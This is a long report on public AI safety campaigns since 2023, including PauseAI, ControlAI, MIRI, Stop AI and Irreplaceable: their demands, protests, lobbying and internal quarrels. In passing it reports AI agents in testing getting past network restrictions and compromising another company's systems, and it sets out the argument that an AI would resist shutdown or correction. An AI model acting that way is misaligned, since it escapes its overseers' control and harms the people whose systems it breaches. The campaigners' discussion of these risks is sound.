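# Public AI safety campaigns since ChatGPT: PauseAI, ControlAI, MIRI and others

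## Why AI risk groups began to address the public in 2023

Public AI safety campaigns try to persuade ordinary citizens that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and to turn their concern into pressure on governments and companies. Most of them date from after November 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anybody could try in a browser. By late 2026 campaigners had held marches and hunger strikes, published a popular book, paid for videos and lobbied the British Parliament. Some want a temporary halt to building more powerful AI, others want a permanent legal ban, and one British group wants randomly chosen citizens to decide.

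### The worry and the dispute over it

Most of these campaigners fear that somebody will build an AI that people cannot control, and that it could kill everyone. The leading companies are trying to build systems that outdo humans at nearly all intellectual work, including the work of improving AI. Engineers train such a system by adjusting an enormous network of numbers until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its aims line by line, and they cannot yet tell from those numbers how it will behave in a new situation. Researchers call the task of giving a system the aims its makers intended "alignment". The campaigners argue that if a system far more capable than its makers had other aims, it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or correcting it, because either would get in the way of those aims, and it might succeed.

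A marcher named Chris, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, said such a system could "extinguish human life in its quest to attain further power". He acknowledged that this sounded like science fiction.

"Extinction risk" here means the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). "Superintelligence" goes beyond AGI and means AI that exceeds human ability in most or all domains. Bills and public statements define superintelligence differently, which matters when someone proposes to outlaw it.

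Many people reject the argument, though they disagree with different steps of it. Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) reports that critics of PauseAI, the oldest of the new protest groups, regard the fear of extinction as paranoia and accuse its supporters of feeding AI hype. Others accept that AI may become dangerous but see little sign of it yet. Callum Burns-Curd, a computing graduate interviewed for Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, doubted that current models had anything like catastrophic capabilities, but he had joined a protest in London because the speed of development alarmed him.

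Critics also object to the proposed remedy. When 1,134 AI insiders asked Washington in July 2026 for a way to slow AI down, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied that the companies "could just stop". Other critics suspected established firms of wanting rules that would keep out smaller rivals. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects these objections, which apply whether or not the danger is real.

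Campaigners can answer the charge of paranoia by pointing to people inside the industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios. His statement is weak evidence that extinction is likely, but somewhat stronger evidence that the problem of control remains open, since OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to deny it.

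The founder of Evitable, a newer campaign group, argues in *AI is not inevitable* that a large risk of humans losing control of superhuman AI, together with a tolerable alternative, is enough to justify action, even without proof that the loss of control will happen. The proposed alternative is to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, under an agreement that governments would verify and enforce. A sceptic could object that the risk is too small to justify such a step, or that governments could not carry it out.

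### What changed with ChatGPT

Before 2023, people worried about AI risk mostly talked to specialists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000 and later based in Berkeley, worked on the mathematics of aligning a system smarter than its designers. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, funded research and brought scientists together. Others joined safety teams inside AI companies or advised officials. This approach made sense at the time because the problem looked technical, a few companies and governments would make the important decisions, and a garbled popular version might have discredited the subject. Campaigners on climate change and animal welfare had presented their causes early on as problems for society at large, but AI risk remained the project of a small, highly educated circle, and few voters had any reason to care about it.

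ChatGPT made worries about powerful AI easier to explain, because listeners who once had to imagine such a machine had probably used a primitive one that week. Journalists wanted stories about it, and there were several in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in TIME magazine calling for a shutdown. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

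Some future organisers trace their decisions to those months. Around the time of the March letter, Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, began gathering people online who wanted an international pause, and the group became PauseAI (Shaastra). Guido Reichstadter, who later helped found the protest group Stop AI, first thought about dangerous AI as a student, but he told Morgan that his fears became concrete when ChatGPT was released (*Inside the AI resistance*, 2026).

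Public opinion is harder to assess. By the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, could cite a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. But agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, so the poll is weak evidence of salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. No one can cleanly separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the scientists who spoke up after its release, or from that of GPT-4, the much stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2023.

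### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the same Center published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, so the heads of three leading AI companies were warning about their own industry. Other signatories include Bill Gates, the climate writer Bill McKibben, the US congressman Ted Lieu and professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, and no leader of Meta signed.

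The statement was deliberately short. In a brief preamble, the Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Common knowledge in this sense requires each researcher to know that many others are worried, and to know that the others know it too. Until then, speaking up feels like a risk to one's reputation. In a forum post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of political opinions a person can voice without seeming extreme.

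A longer text would have attracted fewer signatures. The sentence contains no probability, date, policy or account of how the disaster would happen, so a professor who wanted a moratorium and a chief executive who planned to train a bigger model that autumn could both sign it. The March letter had asked for a particular remedy, which gave people who shared the fear but doubted the remedy a reason not to sign.

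The warning immediately drew suspicion, and the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether it was a marketing ploy. The suspicion was understandable, because an executive who says his product could end the world is also advertising its power. But this explanation fits the executives much better than the academics, many of whom had nothing to sell, and Hinton had just quit his job at Google.

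Later campaigners have cited the statement or its signatories because people who first hear about extinction risk often assume that only cranks believe in it. PauseAI says that "this is not a fringe view" and points to Nobel laureates and the most-cited living AI scientists. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, is both. ControlAI, a group based in London, has a campaign page featuring Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who all signed the statement in 2023. Irreplaceable makes the same point with a newer source. Its page for the *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a student protest planned for 20 October 2026, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent.

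The 2023 statement is weak support for a ban, because its signatories agreed that the risk deserves priority, not that development should stop, as most campaigners want. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it and went on building AI, so anyone who prints their names beside a call for a ban is claiming support the three did not give. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a new statement that explicitly called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Nolan (2025) covered its launch in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*.

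### What counts as a public-facing campaign

From here on, "public-facing campaign" means an effort to inform or mobilise people outside AI research, AI companies and government. A think tank writes analysis and proposals, mainly for officials and their advisers. Professional lobbyists are paid to persuade lawmakers directly on behalf of a client or an industry, and usually don't need to mobilise the public. A political action committee is a US legal entity that raises money and spends it on elections. The distinction depends on whom an organisation asks to act, and many organisations ask more than one audience.

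ControlAI both lobbies lawmakers and campaigns to the public. Its staff worked with parliamentary lawyers on a complete draft bill and presented it to No. 10, the British prime minister's office, according to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page. More than 125 UK lawmakers back its call for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security (Fortune, 2026). The page with the draft bill also has instructions for members of the public who want to support the campaign, and ControlAI runs advertising and petitions aimed at people with no connection to politics. It therefore belongs among the public-facing campaigns, although its work with lawmakers resembles that of a lobbying firm.

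### Theory of change, output, outcome and attribution

A group's theory of change is the chain of steps by which it expects its activities to produce the result it wants. For example, parents who want a pedestrian crossing outside a school might expect leaflets to alarm other parents, those parents to write to the council, and the council to vote for the crossing.

Parents campaigning for a road crossing print 2,000 leaflets and hold three meetings. These are outputs, the things a campaign produces. In June the council approves the crossing, which is an outcome, a change the outputs were meant to bring about. But in April a car had knocked down a cyclist on the same road. Attribution means deciding how much of the June vote would not have happened without the parents, which could be all of it or none. One could get a partial answer by asking the councillors, looking for the crossing in budgets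 drawn up before the first leaflet, or finding a similar town that had an accident but no campaign.

The AI groups face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because AI accidents make world news. In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone who measures a shift in opinion that autumn has to consider whether a campaign or this incident caused it.

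Irreplaceable, the youngest of the main groups, has published a timeline for its strategy in *Our Plan*. It intends to build a base in 2026, form a coalition in 2027, press every candidate in the 2028 elections and have binding federal rules in force by 1 January 2030.

### The main groups

Campaigners sometimes blur the terms used for the demands in the table. A pause is a temporary halt to developing more powerful AI until stated conditions are met. A ban, or prohibition, is a standing legal rule against developing superintelligence. A conditional pause is a company's promise to stop if the other leading developers credibly stop too. Civil disobedience is deliberate, open and non-violent law-breaking as protest.

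| Group | Founded, or turned to the public | Base | Demand | Main tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 2023 | Began in Utrecht; chapters in several countries | Pause on the most powerful AI until people can control it | Volunteer chapters, lawful protest, citizen lobbying |
| ControlAI | 2023; superintelligence campaign since June 2024 | London | Ban on superintelligence | Briefing lawmakers, backed by public pressure |
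| MIRI | Founded 2000; turned to the public from 2023 | Berkeley, California | International halt to work towards superintelligence | A book, essays and interviews |
| Future of Life Institute | Founded 2014; wide public appeal from 2023 | United States | Ban on superintelligence until it is safe, controllable and has public support | Open letters with well-known signatories |
| Stop AI | 2024 | San Francisco Bay Area | Permanent end to the race towards AGI | Civil disobedience |
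| Stop the AI Race | By early 2026 | United States | Conditional pause by the leading companies | Street protest |
| Pull the Plug | Late 2025; public launch January 2026 | United Kingdom | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches and disruption of industry events |
| Evitable | By 2026 | North America | End to the race to develop superintelligence | Informing and organising the public |
| Irreplaceable | August 2026 | United States | "A say", "a stake" and "a slowdown" | Student walkouts and coalition-building |

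Several of these groups grew out of one another. Morgan reports that Reichstadter met his Stop AI co-founder through PauseAI, and that the two bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the head of an AI safety fellowship described Irreplaceable as originating from the Center for AI Safety. The article is openly hostile to Irreplaceable, but if the description is right, the organisation that collected eminent people's signatures for the May 2023 statement had moved on to organising students a little over three years later.

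The newest groups also differ in how much they care about extinction. Campaigners against AI tend to fall into a safety camp, worried about threats to humanity's existence, and an ethics camp, worried about harm that AI already does. Transformer found both at the London protest in February 2026. The founders of Pull the Plug, a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, want the camps to work together. The group's *About Us* describes its members as concerned about their industries, their communities and the environment, and does not mention extinction. Irreplaceable's appeal names jobs, children and electricity bills before it accuses tech executives of building "a doomsday machine". Only the last of its three demands, the slowdown, mentions existential risk.

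## PauseAI: a volunteer protest network

PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, put his job on hold because he felt unable to ignore the danger from AI. PauseAI dates its founding to May 2023 and says its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. For a while the organisation was little more than a Discord server and a weekly call. Volunteers who had mostly never campaigned for anything began handing out flyers and writing to politicians in their own countries. Some of their groups grew into national chapters, while others folded when the one or two people running them got busy or moved away.

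### One name, separate organisations

In February 2024 the network set up a legal entity, the Dutch charitable foundation Stichting PauseAI, also known as PauseAI Global. Meindertsma chairs its unpaid board, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. Until late 2025 a loose group of about twenty people set the direction, with different members attending each meeting. They have since been replaced by a small paid team led by chief executive Maxime Fournes, a mathematician and deep-learning engineer who had volunteered for the cause for two years, mostly building the French chapter.

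PauseAI had 15 national groups in late 2025, according to its newsletter *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, and groups in 17 countries by autumn 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. The groups form a federation in which each chapter adopts the same mission statement, public positions and code of conduct but runs its own campaigns. PauseAI Global licenses the name to the chapters and can withdraw the license from one that departs from the shared documents.

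Joseph Miller's PauseAI UK belongs to this federation. It used to be a division of PauseAI Global, which paid its costs. Under the new model, national chapters are separate legal entities and raise their own money.

PauseAI US is not part of the federation. It shares a name with the other groups but works with them only informally. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, identifies Holly Elmore as its founder and executive director, and Elmore describes a staff of three in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*. An outsider could easily miss the separation, because PauseAI's own history names PauseAI US as an example of the national organisations that run their own campaigns "while we coordinate globally". *Best way to start a local group* describes a volunteer who had already spent time working for PauseAI, applied to start a local chapter, and realised only afterwards that the application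 had gone to PauseAI US.

### What would stop, and for how long

In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) asks for a halt to training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. A system counts as more powerful if it meets any one of these tests:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- its training uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations;
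- its developers can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so outsiders could not compare other models with it exactly. The first two tests give inspectors something they can measure instead. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure of 10^25 operations to decide which models carry extra duties. Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images, would be exempt.

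Companies passed GPT-4 long ago, so in late 2026 the rule would cover almost every new flagship model. Under a second rule, new training runs above a certain size would need approval from an international agency. PauseAI's example of such a threshold is one billion parameters, a thousandth of the size at which the halt begins.

PauseAI models this agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A treaty signed by every member of the United Nations would create it. To catch secret training runs, governments could track the specialised chips, monitor electricity use, inspect data centres and chip factories, trace funding and reward whistleblowers. PauseAI thinks this could work because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. It wants individual countries, above all the United States, to start at once, but accepts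 that none will hold back for long while its rivals carry on.

The pause would end once developers could guarantee that such systems were safe and the systems were under democratic control. PauseAI does not say what evidence would count as a guarantee. It says that the alignment problem may be unsolvable and that, if so, nobody should ever train such systems. The pause could therefore last forever, although PauseAI is not asking for a permanent ban at the outset. Another version of the text, which the website AI for Less Suffering quotes, would let a sufficiently large coalition of countries veto the release of a superhuman system that had been judged safe if they objected to the instructions it received or to the values its makers had given it.

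PauseAI's plan for when training becomes cheap is the hardest part of its proposal to defend. Better chips and methods lower the cost every year, and PauseAI expects that somebody will eventually be able to train a dangerous system for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. Inspecting data centres would then achieve little. The proposal therefore considers limits on faster hardware and on publishing more efficient training methods, and compares the limits on publication to existing bans on illegal pornography. Someone who supports inspecting a few hundred data centres might not want governments to censor computer science papers. PauseAI could reply that an early treaty would provide time before that choice arises, but a pause with no end date would eventually require making it.

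### How protest is supposed to produce a treaty

PauseAI's theory of change starts from the idea that politicians who believe in AI risk may not act on it without public pressure. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026), Matilda da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing. None of her voters has written to her about it, and acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting. They say they met a real example at their conference in Brussels in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support.

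According to Da Rui and Fournes, a treaty needs voters who will reward leaders for signing, experts who agree that a pause is the responsible course, willing governments in several major powers, a workable legal and technical design, and people ready to turn a shocking event into political action. PauseAI aims to win over voters, put pressure on governments and prepare people to act after such an event. It leaves the expert case to scientists and most of the drafting to organisations such as MIRI. Da Rui and Fournes describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would back a better one if it appeared. They chose it as the demand because a movement needs something simple to rally around.

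In this plan, protests mainly serve to show politicians how many people care. Meindertsma has said that they are a small part of the work and that volunteers got most of their results by lobbying out of public view. PauseAI US also wants a treaty, but expects to have most of its effect by shifting the Overton window, which would make milder safety measures easier to pass.

A would-be donor who commented on the LessWrong copy of da Rui and Fournes's post liked the strategy but had not given any money, because the federation does not operate in the United States or China, where companies build frontier AI. The donor guessed that a treaty was three times more likely to succeed if it started with American policymakers than with Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. A director of PauseAI Australia replied that his country is on good terms with Washington and trades heavily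 with Beijing, so it can press both governments. His initial gut estimate of the chance of a pause treaty was about 15 percent, and he had since raised it, though to nowhere near 50. These are all guesses, but allied governments would still have to persuade Washington to restrain its own most valuable companies, and PauseAI says little about how they would do it.

Another commenter passed on a worry from a private chat that if a movement creates a general demand to "do something about AI", more skilled operators may decide what gets done. AI companies might set up a consortium to regulate themselves, have the treaty name it as the body that licenses "safety research", and carry on while everyone else has to stop. The commenter cited as a precedent the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created to restrain the railways but which the railways may have ended up using against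 competitors.

PauseAI replied that organised members with a precise demand are harder to redirect than an angry crowd. This argument has some merit, and a volunteer described one case that supports it. When somebody suggested ethical-investment guidelines for AI at a meeting of national chapters, a member with experience of climate campaigning warned within minutes that companies could exploit them, and gave examples from greenwashing. But the 2024 proposal specifies how large a training run may be while remaining vague about who would run the agency that grants permission, which is where a captured treaty would go wrong.

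### What a local group does

PauseAI UK asks its local groups to give a standard talk on AI risk to one audience after another, lobby local politicians, and get people to protests. PauseAI has written guides to flyering, lobbying, protesting and organising, and it gives small grants to volunteers with a project. In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to new cities to help plan each group's first event, and the group then joins a monthly call with the other groups. Supporters can use an online tool to send a representative a personalised email in under a minute. PauseAI says its first campaign with the tool, around the AI summit in India in early 2026, produced thousands of emails in fourteen countries. It also says its German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag.

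In the same LessWrong discussion, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia who works in IT said that before such help existed, drafting the first email to a politician took about six hours. At the meeting, the politician's staffer said that AI policy was another department's business and that no constituent had ever raised the subject. The volunteer found this hard to believe, given how worried Australians say they are in surveys, and left demoralised. The chapter now shares sample emails, compares the replies, and can send an experienced member along to a first meeting. One supporter in Tasmania was offered a meeting after sending a single letter. The staffer's remark, if true, supports PauseAI's central claim that concern in opinion polls rarely turns into pressure that politicians notice.

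The network also trains its organisers at events called PauseCon. About 60 volunteers attended the first, in London in June 2025, and about 80 from fifteen countries attended one in Brussels in February 2026. An attendee's account, *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, describes sign-making, lobbying practice, meetings and a protest. Local organisers there shared methods such as recruiting at festivals and returning repeatedly to the same representative.

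It takes effort to keep recruits focused on extinction. PauseAI's Australian director estimates that about half the people who join his chapter care much more about other risks or grievances. A supporter who went to the joint march with Pull the Plug in February 2026 complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction. The supporter also disputed PauseAI's claim that people who came because of AI's present harms "converged on the pause ask" at the assembly afterwards. The supporter said that people sat at tables and listed their concerns, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. This is only one attendee's account, but the attendee was sympathetic to PauseAI and was considering a donation.

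PauseAI keeps its protests within the law. It asks protesters to accept a code of conduct in which they promise to avoid "physical or verbal aggression" and to treat police and bystanders with respect. PauseAI lost some committed people over the rule, including Reichstadter of Stop AI, who had once led one of its volunteer teams. In April 2026, PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the firebombing after the arrest of a suspect who had posted 34 messages on the group's public Discord server.

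### The protests and who counted them

PauseAI timed many of its early protests to international AI summits. Its supporters demonstrated outside the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023. In May 2024, before the Seoul summit, they held protests in thirteen countries, including the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany and Australia. For the Paris summit in February 2025, they added protests in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. PauseAI calls the 2025 protest larger than the previous one, but its history gives no attendance figures for any of these events, from Brussels on, so "larger" could mean that protests took place in more places rather than that more people attended.

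PauseAI says its June 2025 protest outside Google DeepMind's London office was its biggest up to then. Transformer put the crowd at "just a few dozen people". If both are right, the gatherings in the thirteen-country protest must have been very small.

Attendance in London has grown since. About 300 people joined the February 2026 march, though PauseAI UK estimates that half of them came with Pull the Plug. In autumn 2026 PauseAI UK held a march of its own, and Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds" of protesters without saying who had counted them. PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, 300 people in February would become about 600 by the end of September, but "hundreds" is too vague to show whether attendance grew.

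### The Google DeepMind letter

The June 2025 protest was part of PauseAI's most specific campaign against a company. At the Seoul summit Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to assess the risks of powerful models before release and to be open about the process. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, but published safety information about it only weeks later. PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises. In August the British chapter published an open letter asking Hassabis to honour them, and 63 UK politicians signed.

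TIME magazine broke the story and also established that Google had not given the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before the release. Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and the institute and other outside testers had examined the model.

Google probably fell short of what most readers of the commitments would have expected, without clearly violating their wording. The companies agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how, "if at all", governments take part in assessing risk. A company could release a model without showing it to any government first and still comply. The complaint about late publication is stronger because the companies did promise to be transparent with the public, but the commitments set no publication deadline for each new model.

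A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. PauseAI UK suggests that the letter contributed to this. The timing fits, and the letter had made the earlier lack of access publicly embarrassing. But Google already worked with the institute and might have planned this anyway, and only people inside the two organisations would know why the decision changed. The letter had a clearer effect in Parliament. In December 2025, MPs held a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall that PauseAI UK had proposed, and several MPs who had signed the letter spoke in it.

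### The break with PauseAI US

In the summer of 2026 the shared name led to an open quarrel. Da Rui and Fournes had noted, in a post written partly to ask for money, that PauseAI US was "a distinct entity" with different leaders. Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety, replied on LessWrong that nobody could judge PauseAI without knowing what its American namesake had done. He accused Elmore of attacking him repeatedly on X for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, comparing him to a supporter of slavery, and speculating about his motives. He wrote that she had treated other people in AI safety the same way. He had asked both organisations to object and said that both had refused. He did not accept that Elmore's posts were a private matter, because she had written that they represented the worldview of PauseAI US. He added that he still told some people that donating to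 PauseAI US would suit their values.

A PauseAI US employee replied that the organisation's top priority was getting volunteers into meetings with congressional offices in their home districts, not Elmore's posts. The employee agreed with Elmore that joining an AI company is wrong, especially for anyone who believes the company may destroy humanity, and said this applied to sales and design staff too. Another commenter called the reply a deflection because Kasten had complained about personal abuse. PauseAI asked for a few days to get the history right, then said Fournes would answer when he returned from leave.

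By early September PauseAI had emailed its supporters to say that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". Commenters under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quote its explanation that it was willing to criticise harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character as incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. This reasoning applies the ban on verbal aggression in the protesters' code to a leader's social media posts.

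Several commenters accepted the decision but disliked the argument for it. Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's place he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the organisation's name, but he declined to endorse every reason in the email. Others thought it absurd to call a judgement of character a kind of violence. They argued that people decide whom to trust by judging character, and that a movement that wants to stop a few executives from building something dangerous will have to discuss whether those executives can be trusted. One commenter suspected that PauseAI was trying to placate large donors whom Elmore had angered.

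In a post that one commenter quoted, Elmore wrote that "it's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them". She holds that there is no right way to deliver this message, because the people who need to hear it are doing wrong and don't want to hear it. Her defenders said that harsh criticism makes others feel free to say milder things, and that ordinary people will be far angrier than she is once they understand what the companies are attempting. A sceptic replied that this sort of moral condemnation had not worked well for animal advocates. Someone who had considered joining PauseAI UK said they hesitated because PauseAI seemed to endorse Elmore's approach.

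The longest argument was over her call for "Nuremberg trials" of AI company employees. Critics associated the phrase with retroactive laws and executions, and feared it would alienate safety researchers inside the companies, whose findings PauseAI could otherwise show to politicians. One defender replied that societies use criminal trials instead of violence, and wanted prosecutions under existing laws, such as reckless endangerment laws.

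People who argue on LessWrong are a small and unusual group, so the thread is a poor guide to what most volunteers thought. It does show a practical problem caused by the break. PauseAI said in its email that it looked forward to working with supporters in the United States, but it had no American chapter for them to join.

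## ControlAI's campaigns, from deepfakes to superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who had worked on AI policy at the London start-up Conjecture, founded ControlAI in October 2023 and still runs it. The group formed to influence what governments would agree at the Bletchley Park summit in November, while PauseAI's volunteers prepared to protest outside. Dave Kasten, who later complained about PauseAI US, handled policy and operations for ControlAI in 2025. ControlAI began with extinction risk, spent about half a year on deepfakes, then returned to extinction risk with a plan for stopping superintelligence.

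### Bletchley and the EU AI Act

ControlAI's first target was the "responsible scaling policy". A company with such a policy keeps building more powerful models but promises to add safeguards, or to stop, if tests reveal certain dangerous abilities. ControlAI thought these promises would let companies scale without limit, and it did not want the summit to endorse them. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper written for the summit, makes the underlying argument. It traces extinction risk chiefly to "scaling", the building of ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems. It proposes that developers show evidence that a model keeps the risk below an acceptable level, whereas under a scaling policy the company itself decides what is acceptable.

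ControlAI also commissioned a YouGov poll in Britain, in which 60 percent of respondents backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023).

The summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling policies. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* takes credit for reversing an endorsement, but gives no evidence that the organisers had planned one. It also lists as an achievement a speech in which, it says, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, recognised AI as a "major extinction risk". Sunak actually spoke, more mildly, of losing control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". Any victory over scaling policies was brief, because at the Seoul summit six months later leading companies promised something very similar, to publish thresholds for intolerable risk.

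The second campaign concerned the European Union's AI Act. Negotiators were close to finishing the law when Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other companies build products on. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that the talks stalled on 10 November. ControlAI argued that exempting these models would leave the most powerful AI unregulated and make small firms liable for faults in models they had not built.

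In December the negotiators kept rules for foundation models, including extra duties for the largest ones. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists the exemption as "defeated". But the European Parliament had wanted such rules since June, and Davies (2023) reported an open letter in which experts urged governments not to leave regulation to the companies. The Future of Life Institute also campaigned against the exemption, and its *Protect the EU AI Act* accused the three governments of shielding European firms such as Mistral. ControlAI, then about two months old, may have added to the pressure, but it was one of many sources of it.

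### How the deepfake ban would have worked

From December 2023 to June 2024, ControlAI campaigned to ban deepfakes. Its *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) defines them as AI-generated voices, images or videos, made without consent, that a reasonable person would mistake for real. The definition excludes satire, memes and parody. ControlAI argued that punishing only the people who make deepfakes would fail, because billions of people can use the tools and many offenders are under age. Only a few companies supply the underlying models, so ControlAI wanted the law to start with them.

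Suppose someone uses an app built on another company's image model to make a fake nude picture of a colleague. Under ControlAI's proposal, that person and anyone who shared the picture would have committed a crime, and the colleague could sue for damages. The company running the app would have to show that it had made reasonable efforts to detect and block such requests.

The model's developer would have the heaviest burden. It would have to show that it had used reasonable techniques to stop the model from producing sexual deepfakes or fraudulent content, and that users could not easily bypass them. It would also have to guarantee that its training data contained no illegal material. ControlAI compared this with how societies treat child abuse material and malware.

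Developers that publish their models for anyone to download would find these duties hardest to meet. Users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, so the developer could hardly show that the safeguards are difficult to circumvent. A strict court might in effect have outlawed the open release of capable image models, which would have gone much further than banning fake nudes.

ControlAI cited a British poll with 86 percent in favour of a ban on deepfakes and 5 percent against. Its *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 legislators from across the United Kingdom endorsed its policy and that there was a supportive motion in the Scottish Parliament. ControlAI also drafted bills for Britain and the United States, and says it "spearheaded" an international coalition, the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. The Future of Life Institute says that it launched the coalition itself, and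 its *Combatting Deepfakes* names ControlAI as one supporter alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and women's rights organisations. In a 2025 submission to the US government, ControlAI called itself "a member" of the coalition.

Lawmakers later acted mostly against the people who make or share deepfakes and the platforms that host them. *Deepfake Defences*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, noted that sharing deepfake intimate images was already an offence in Britain. In 2025 Parliament also made it a crime to create them. Baroness Owen, who had pressed for the new offence in the House of Lords, is on ControlAI's list of supporters, though she also ran her own campaign. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish deepfake intimate images and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint.

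Neither country's new offence requires developers to prove that their models resist misuse. Both concern intimate images, while ControlAI's definition also included fraud and misinformation. There was support elsewhere for holding developers responsible. In February 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission floated rules that would make companies liable if their products let people generate impersonations, according to the law firm Freshfields. The same month, *Disrupting the Deepfake Pipeline in Europe* (Tsalidis, 2024) argued that a new EU directive on violence against women could make model developers criminally accountable.

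### A Narrow Path

In October 2024 ControlAI published a much broader plan, *A Narrow Path*. It assumes that AI could cause human extinction, and looks for a response that would solve the problem for at least 20 years without one country imposing it on the rest. The plan has three phases. In the first, Safety, countries pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In the second, Stability, international bodies prevent rivalry between states or secret development from breaking down those restrictions. In the third, Flourishing, scientists learn to measure intelligence and to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

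Miotti explained the 20-year figure in Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024). He called it a "forcing function" because planners given a definite figure have to check whether their measures would last that long. He also thought governments would need most of that time to build the institutions and the science. Developers can predict that a model trained with more computing power will be better overall, but not which skills it will gain. Miotti compared this to the study of heat before anyone had a proper measure of temperature.

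Since nobody can yet measure how close a system is to superintelligence, the plan also prohibits abilities that could lead there. starship006 (2024), a blogger who reviewed it, lists four conditions, and ControlAI's later submission to the US government fills them in:

- AI systems must not improve or develop other AI systems, which could set off progress too fast for people to supervise.
- They must not be able to break out of the environment their developers have set for them, for example by getting into outside networks.
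- They must not be "unbounded", meaning that developers need a sound case that a system will stay predictable and controllable.
- They must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.

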